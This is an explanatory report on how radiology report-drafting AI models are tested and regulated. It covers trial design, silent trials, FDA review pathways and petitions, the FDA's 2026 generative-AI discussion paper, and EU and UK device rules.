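The guidelines cover what to report, not how to run a good study, so a team can follow one fully and still describe a weak design. A team can also fill in a checklist without disclosing everything. In one completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, a research team left the entries for sample size, error analysis, registration and protocol blank. Even then, readers can see what is missing more easily than they could without a checklist.

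### Whether every model needs a randomized trial

In the hypothetical hospital, stages 3 to 5 take nearly eight months if the five pilot radiologists read half of the films. This estimate excludes grading, contracts and ethical approval. The developer may have released a better version of the model by then.

A trial of patient outcomes would take much longer. Suppose a missed finding seriously harms one emergency patient in 1,000, and drafts would halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the trial would need about 47,000 patients in each group, or more than two and a half years of the hospital's films. If the drafts do work this well, about 18 more patients would be seriously harmed each year the hospital goes without them.

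The same numbers support running a trial. If drafts doubled the rate of harm instead, the number of harmed patients would rise from about 37 to 73 a year. Without a comparison group, that increase could easily go unnoticed because it would be spread over a year and many doctors. Tests of the model alone wouldn't predict the increase if it came from radiologists searching less carefully, as the readers in Taib and colleagues' mammography study may have done. *DEPLOYR* makes the general point that the final test of a model is its effect on a clinical or operational outcome, not its accuracy on new patients.

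Randomized trials of clinical AI are feasible. Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found 86 of them, 81% with a positive result on their main measure. That rate may be high because investigators choose promising systems or because journals publish fewer of the failures.

Several compromises are meant to provide some of the benefit of a trial at a lower cost. Because trials are expensive, *AI as an intervention* recommends using silent trials and past records to select the model most worth testing. One of its methods, off-policy evaluation, uses records of earlier decisions to estimate what would have happened under a different policy. This method is poorly suited to models that draft reports, because past records don't show what a radiologist would have written after reading the model's draft.

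*DEPLOYR* suggests another method for software that shows an alert only when the estimated risk exceeds a threshold. Patients just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike, so a difference in their outcomes can be attributed to the alert. This method could measure the effect of a pneumothorax warning, but only for patients near the threshold. It can't evaluate drafts that radiologists receive for every patient.

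A more promising compromise for drafts is to keep randomizing after the main trial. The hospital could withhold the model's draft for a random 10% of films, or about 3,650 a year. By grading those reports and an equal number written with drafts, it could estimate the difference in rates of critical errors to within about 0.8 percentage points each year. The comparison can continue through model updates, although pooling results across versions might hide a bad one. Withholding some drafts also keeps radiologists reading films without help, which may preserve their skills.

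It makes more sense to require a randomized trial for each new use of a model than for each new version. If the same radiologists continue to edit the same kind of draft, a routine update probably needs only a re-test on stored films, a short silent run and continued randomization. A new trial is justified when the model's role changes, for example if emergency doctors start acting on drafts before a radiologist has signed them.

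Updates that make the drafts more persuasive are harder to classify, because re-testing the model alone can't show whether radiologists will catch fewer of its errors. The hospital should repeat the supervised pilot after any update that noticeably changes how the drafts read or the kinds of errors they contain.

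## What regulators require before clinical use

A hospital that followed the plan above would know more about its model than regulators usually require a manufacturer to show. In the United States, a company can often sell image-reading software after tests on stored images and a reader study, without a prospective trial. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not authorized any report-drafting VLMs by late June 2026, according to *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026), and it appears to have authorized none since.

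### How the FDA reviews image-reading software

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. Some software that supports a doctor's decisions is exempt, and the FDA updated its guidance on that exemption in January 2026. But an expert quoted in AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* notes that software that analyzes images directly is still a device.

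The exemption may cover software that proposes a summary with a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings alone. Such software could therefore be used without FDA review, but software that wrote the same summary from the image would need review.

Most devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, called the predicate, meaning it has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. If a low- or moderate-risk product has no suitable predicate, the manufacturer can request De Novo review, in which the FDA judges the product on its own merits. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type with its own conditions, and later products can use this one as their predicate. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which is more demanding.

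De Novo decisions are rare for AI devices. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps manufacturers with FDA submissions, counted 86 AI devices authorized in the second quarter of 2026, 84 through 510(k) clearance and 2 through De Novo review. Radiology accounted for 59 of the 86. Clearance can be fairly quick. The FDA received Harrison.ai's application for a product that flags urgent scans on November 28, 2025, and cleared the product 95 days later (FDA, 2026).

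The evidence usually comes from testing the software alone on stored images with a reference standard. For software meant to help radiologists detect or diagnose disease, the manufacturer must also show that readers do better with it. According to the American College of Radiology (ACR), the FDA commonly recommends a study in which several readers interpret the same cases, but the regulations don't explicitly require that design. Of the six levels of evidence described at the start, a standalone test is level 2 and a reader study is an experimental version of level 3. A manufacturer can usually get clearance without showing that the software changed treatment or helped patients do better.

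### An attempt to skip the review

In October 2025, Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software, including tools that detect, diagnose or triage, from 510(k) review under certain conditions. The exemption would have let a manufacturer with an earlier clearance bring related products to market with its own plan for monitoring them. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the company complained that the US process is burdensome compared with Europe's and that manufacturers therefore often offer American hospitals a reduced version of their products.

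Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition. RSNA argued that performance depends heavily on the training data, the patients, the type of scan and the clinical workflow, so success with one product is weak evidence that the next will work. The Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organizations, wrote that the current system "successfully filters out under-performing algorithms", as quoted in Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*.

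The FDA refused on April 1, 2026, and its reply supports the coalition's claim. It had looked at every clearance over several years for one type of computer-aided detection or diagnosis software. According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reviewers had put each of those applications on hold at some point, partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the manufacturers had obtained clearance for similar software before. This is good evidence that experience doesn't guarantee an adequate test, although a hold may have led only to an extra analysis.

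The petition also stated that radiologists would readily notice a change that made the software less safe. The FDA disagreed, because the true diagnosis may emerge only after a wrong output has done harm. For example, a radiologist who sees a suspicious mark on a mammogram often can't tell without a biopsy whether it is a false alarm. In studies by Taib and colleagues and by Pesapane and colleagues, readers often followed the software's mistakes, which also supports the FDA's position.

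### Report-drafting models so far

Three companies have received the FDA's breakthrough designation for software that drafts radiology reports: Cognita in March 2026, Aidoc in June and Harrison.ai in November. The designation gives a company more frequent contact with the FDA and priority in the review queue. It is not an authorization, and the FDA doesn't usually explain why a product qualified. According to Harrison.ai, only 16% of designated devices have reached the market.

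The FDA has not authorized a report-drafting VLM, so it has no summary listing the test cases, hospitals, reference standard and results for one. The little public evidence comes from the companies. AuntMinnie's *Cognita CXR AI secures U.S. FDA breakthrough device designation* reports that in an internal validation, radiologists' detection improved by 16% to 65% "for certain findings" and their efficiency by 18%. The choice of findings matters a great deal, but the brief announcement doesn't name them.

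The company's press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), cites a pilot reader study in which drafts cut reporting time by 49% (95% interval 43% to 54%). In a separate internal test on 14 important findings, the drafts contained an average of 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. This suggests that the drafts could help, but a radiologist may reject a correct finding. The 63% figure also doesn't count abnormalities that the radiologist would have found alone but overlooks because the draft omits them.

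Aidoc's breakthrough designation covers its software's detection and description of four life-threatening findings, but the planned product would draft reports covering more than 100, according to Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*. The usual evidence is poorly suited to a draft report that covers so many findings. The hypothetical hospital needed 203 positive cases for one estimate of sensitivity. At that rate, 100 findings would require about 20,300 positive examples, and a finding present in one film in 1,000 would require about 203,000 films. Cognita's chief executive, Louis Blankemeier, told Palmer that testing every finding would be "infeasible".

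False alarms also add up. If a model checks for 100 independent findings with a specificity of 99% for each, the chance that its draft for a healthy patient contains at least one false finding is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

or 63%. With a specificity of 99.9%, the chance is still about 10%. A specificity that is perfectly acceptable in a pneumothorax detector would make a report-drafting model useless.

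The FDA has cleared products that use the same technology for narrower tasks. In September 2026, DeepHealth received clearance for chest X-ray software built on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that developers adapt to particular tasks. The software marks suspected abnormalities but doesn't write the report, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The FDA had already cleared UpDoc, a conversational tool that uses a language model and works under a clinician's supervision, in December 2025. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a fixed protocol behind the conversation that determines what UpDoc does. Both manufacturers had to test a far smaller range of outputs than they would have for a free-text report.

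### The FDA's proposals for generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper states that it is not guidance and does not change policy, so a manufacturer applying in December 2026 still faces the existing rules. But the paper gives the clearest account so far of how much weight the FDA might give to benchmarks.

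The first idea is to match the evidence to the risk, which depends on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low risk, while advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain is high risk, even though both are only information. Draft chest reports are hard to place on this scale because a radiologist checks each one, which lowers the risk, but a missed pneumothorax could be fatal. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has not said how much testing each level of risk would require.

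The second idea is to evaluate software somewhat as medicine evaluates doctors, who qualify without being tested on every case they might meet. The manufacturer would first run benchmarks for clinical knowledge, safety, consistency and performance in different groups of patients. It would have to test the finished product rather than rely on results for the foundation model alone. For example, MedGemma's published scores wouldn't be enough for a product built on MedGemma. The FDA recognizes that public benchmarks may have leaked into training data, may be too easy for current models and may not represent real patients.

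Benchmarking "may not fully establish" how a device will perform in clinical use, so the FDA would add what it calls clinical confirmation. The FDA lists five approaches to it, in order of increasing rigor. The examples in the right-hand column come from the studies described above.

| Approach | What the manufacturer does | Similar study |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Runs the device on recorded data from real patients | The comparison of AIRead with same-day CT scans |
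| Shadow deployment | Runs it on live cases and hides the output | Northwestern's pneumothorax alerts |
| Standardized patients | Has trained actors use it | None, since it suits chatbots better than image reading |
| Clinician adjudication | Has clinicians judge its output on real cases | The RADPEER grading in Seoul |
| Prospective study | Tests it in patient care, sometimes with randomization | The Janus-Pro-CXR trial |

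Not every device would need a prospective study. For free text with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with either the consensus of a panel of clinicians or a "median clinician in practice". The choice between them could decide whether a product passes, because radiologists' own reports got much worse ratings from the graders in Seoul than in the MAIRA-X study.

The FDA would also consider letting a language model grade the outputs, provided it is independent of the manufacturer and the developer of the foundation model. Innolitics, which has promoted this idea since 2024, suggests that experts might annotate 1,000 reports and leave the other 9,000 to a model trained on their annotations. This would save a lot of money, but people would need to check a random sample of the model's grades by hand, because a model that consistently misses one type of error would miss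 it in all 9,000 reports.

### Updates after authorization

A manufacturer normally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It can avoid some of these new applications by submitting a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), in which it states what it intends to change, how it will test each new version and what results it will accept. If the FDA authorizes the plan, changes that follow it need no further application. Innolitics found PCCPs in 12 of the 86 authorizations from the second quarter of 2026. Qure.ai's chest X-ray software, which the FDA cleared in February 2026, also has one, according to Hall (2026), in *FDA Clears Emerging AI-Powered CXR Software from Qure.ai*.

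These plans work best when the manufacturer controls the model. If a company builds its product on another developer's foundation model, that model may change without the company's knowledge. The FDA has asked how manufacturers should detect such changes. It has also proposed a voluntary confidential file in which the foundation model's developer could describe its training data, known failures and commitments to announce updates.

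The most contentious proposal is to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can reveal failures nobody predicted. It also admits that the proposal appeals to manufacturers commercially because they could pay for much of the evidence out of sales. FDA (2026) links the discussion paper to the Trump administration's aim of bringing medical AI to market faster.

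In April, the FDA denied an exemption request for radiology AI devices and kept the review, partly because of the limits of monitoring, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review. Those limits are the best argument against replacing review with monitoring. If hospitals rarely learn the true diagnosis, an ordinary monitoring system can't count missed findings. The proposal is safer if independent clinicians regularly grade a random sample of reports, which is one of the options in the discussion paper, but someone would have to pay them. The American Hospital Association sees gaps in how the current system tracks performance in use, according to the trade magazine 24x7. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want developers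 to be responsible for safety and performance.

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments, with conflicting advice. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. After an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, the main guidance documents took years to appear, and in the meantime the FDA set much of its policy through decisions on individual products. The FDA may therefore define the required evidence more through its decision on the first report-drafting VLM to pass review than through any document now in preparation.

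### Europe and the United Kingdom

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis is usually at least class IIa, so a notified body must assess it before it can carry the CE mark. Manufacturers apply to one of these private certification organizations rather than to a central agency. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death.

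The manufacturer must also carry out a clinical evaluation, a documented review of all the relevant clinical data, and keep it up to date while the product is on sale. Under EU guidance, the evaluation of software covers whether the output is related to the medical condition, whether the software computes it correctly, and whether the result is useful for the intended patients and users. A new prospective study is not always necessary, since published work and recorded data may be enough. The public can see less of the evidence than in the US, because the regulation requires a published summary of clinical performance only for implants and class III devices.

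The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in medical devices that a notified body must assess. These include managing the quality of training data, keeping logs, designing the product for human oversight and testing its accuracy and robustness. The Act as passed in 2024 would apply these duties from August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the date to August 2, 2028. The Medical Device Regulation therefore remains the main requirement as of December 2026.

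Software certified in Europe can have more autonomy than any of the drafting tools under development in the US. Vara, a breast-screening company, received a European certificate in September 2026 for software that reports normal mammograms without direct review by a radiologist, according to Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*. The certificate covers 32 countries. The MASAI trial doesn't provide evidence for this use, because at least one radiologist read every examination in that trial and could find cancers the software missed.

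In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices and generally accepts the CE mark in Great Britain during a transition period. Since June 2025, stricter rules have required manufacturers to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents sooner. The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a program in which companies and regulators work out how to test products that fit poorly into the existing rules. Its first group included software from Philips that writes the summary at the end of a radiology report. Taking part doesn't count as approval, so manufacturers must still meet the ordinary requirements.

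### Uses that no regulator has reviewed

These rules depend on what the maker says a product is for. A patient can upload a scan to a general-purpose chatbot and ask for a diagnosis, even if its developer never presented or tested it as a medical product. The FDA regulates generative AI only when it counts as a device, and Covington points out that the discussion paper doesn't settle which functions count.

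This gap is worrying because patients are the least able to notice a mistake. For this reason, the FDA is considering whether software for patients carries more risk than software for clinicians, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). If a model described an image it had never received, as the models in *Mirage* did, a radiologist would recognize the error at once, but a patient whose upload had failed might believe the diagnosis. In the FDA's view, an instruction still counts as an instruction when the software adds "talk to your doctor."

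Another gap concerns models that developers distribute for others to adapt. Mosaic Clinical Technologies, part of the large US practice Radiology Partners, petitioned the FDA about them on August 12, 2026 (date from RT Medical). According to AuntMinnie's *Radiology Partners unit Mosaic petitions FDA on imaging AI regulation*, Mosaic argues that a VLM designed, trained and marketed for reading medical images is a device even if a hospital will train it further before using it. Mosaic also wants the FDA to define the responsibilities of developers, distributors and hospitals. It has a commercial interest in the answer, since it owns Cognita, whose model is going through FDA review while competitors may be distributing theirs without it. The question is still worth asking, because if the developer calls its model a component and the hospital calls its use of the model the practice of medicine,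 nobody may have to show that the combination works.

Mosaic focuses on companies that sell models and does not address what a hospital owes its patients when it uses a model it built itself. EU law lets hospitals make and use their own devices under certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets the patients' needs.

Companies can't sell report-drafting software in the US before authorization, so until then it can be used only in research. Palmer found that radiology practices were already using it in studies approved by ethics boards, including at Radiology Partners and among Aidoc's customers. One customer, Hartford HealthCare, planned to try Aidoc's software in its emergency departments and intensive care units. Such studies are a sensible way to collect the missing evidence if they have a comparison group and their results are published. Harrison.ai has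 also released a model, Harrison.Rad 2, for research use only. That label means the model hasn't passed review, but doesn't indicate how well it works.

### Whether retrospective evidence is enough

Regulators have good reasons to accept tests on stored images. A manufacturer can collect hundreds of rare but dangerous findings from old records, whereas collecting them in a live study might take years. Nobody is at risk if the software fails during the test. Requiring a prospective trial for each product would also be a heavy burden, since the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025. According to slides from a National Academies workshop, the total number of cleared AI devices was 1,451 in 2026, including 1,104 in radiology. For a tool that measures a structure or marks a spot for a radiologist to check, a large test on stored images from several hospitals and a reader study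 may well be enough.

Critics can point to failures that such tests missed, including the image-format fault in Kwong and colleagues' kidney model. The later evidence is often missing too. Few of the papers in Antonissen and colleagues' review of products certified for Europe were prospective.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because silent trials are also prospective and cost far less than randomized ones. The FDA's list already includes them as "shadow deployment." Regulators could require a silent trial at several hospitals before authorizing any report-drafting model. The manufacturer would still need a study of signed reports, either before selling the product or as a binding condition of selling it.
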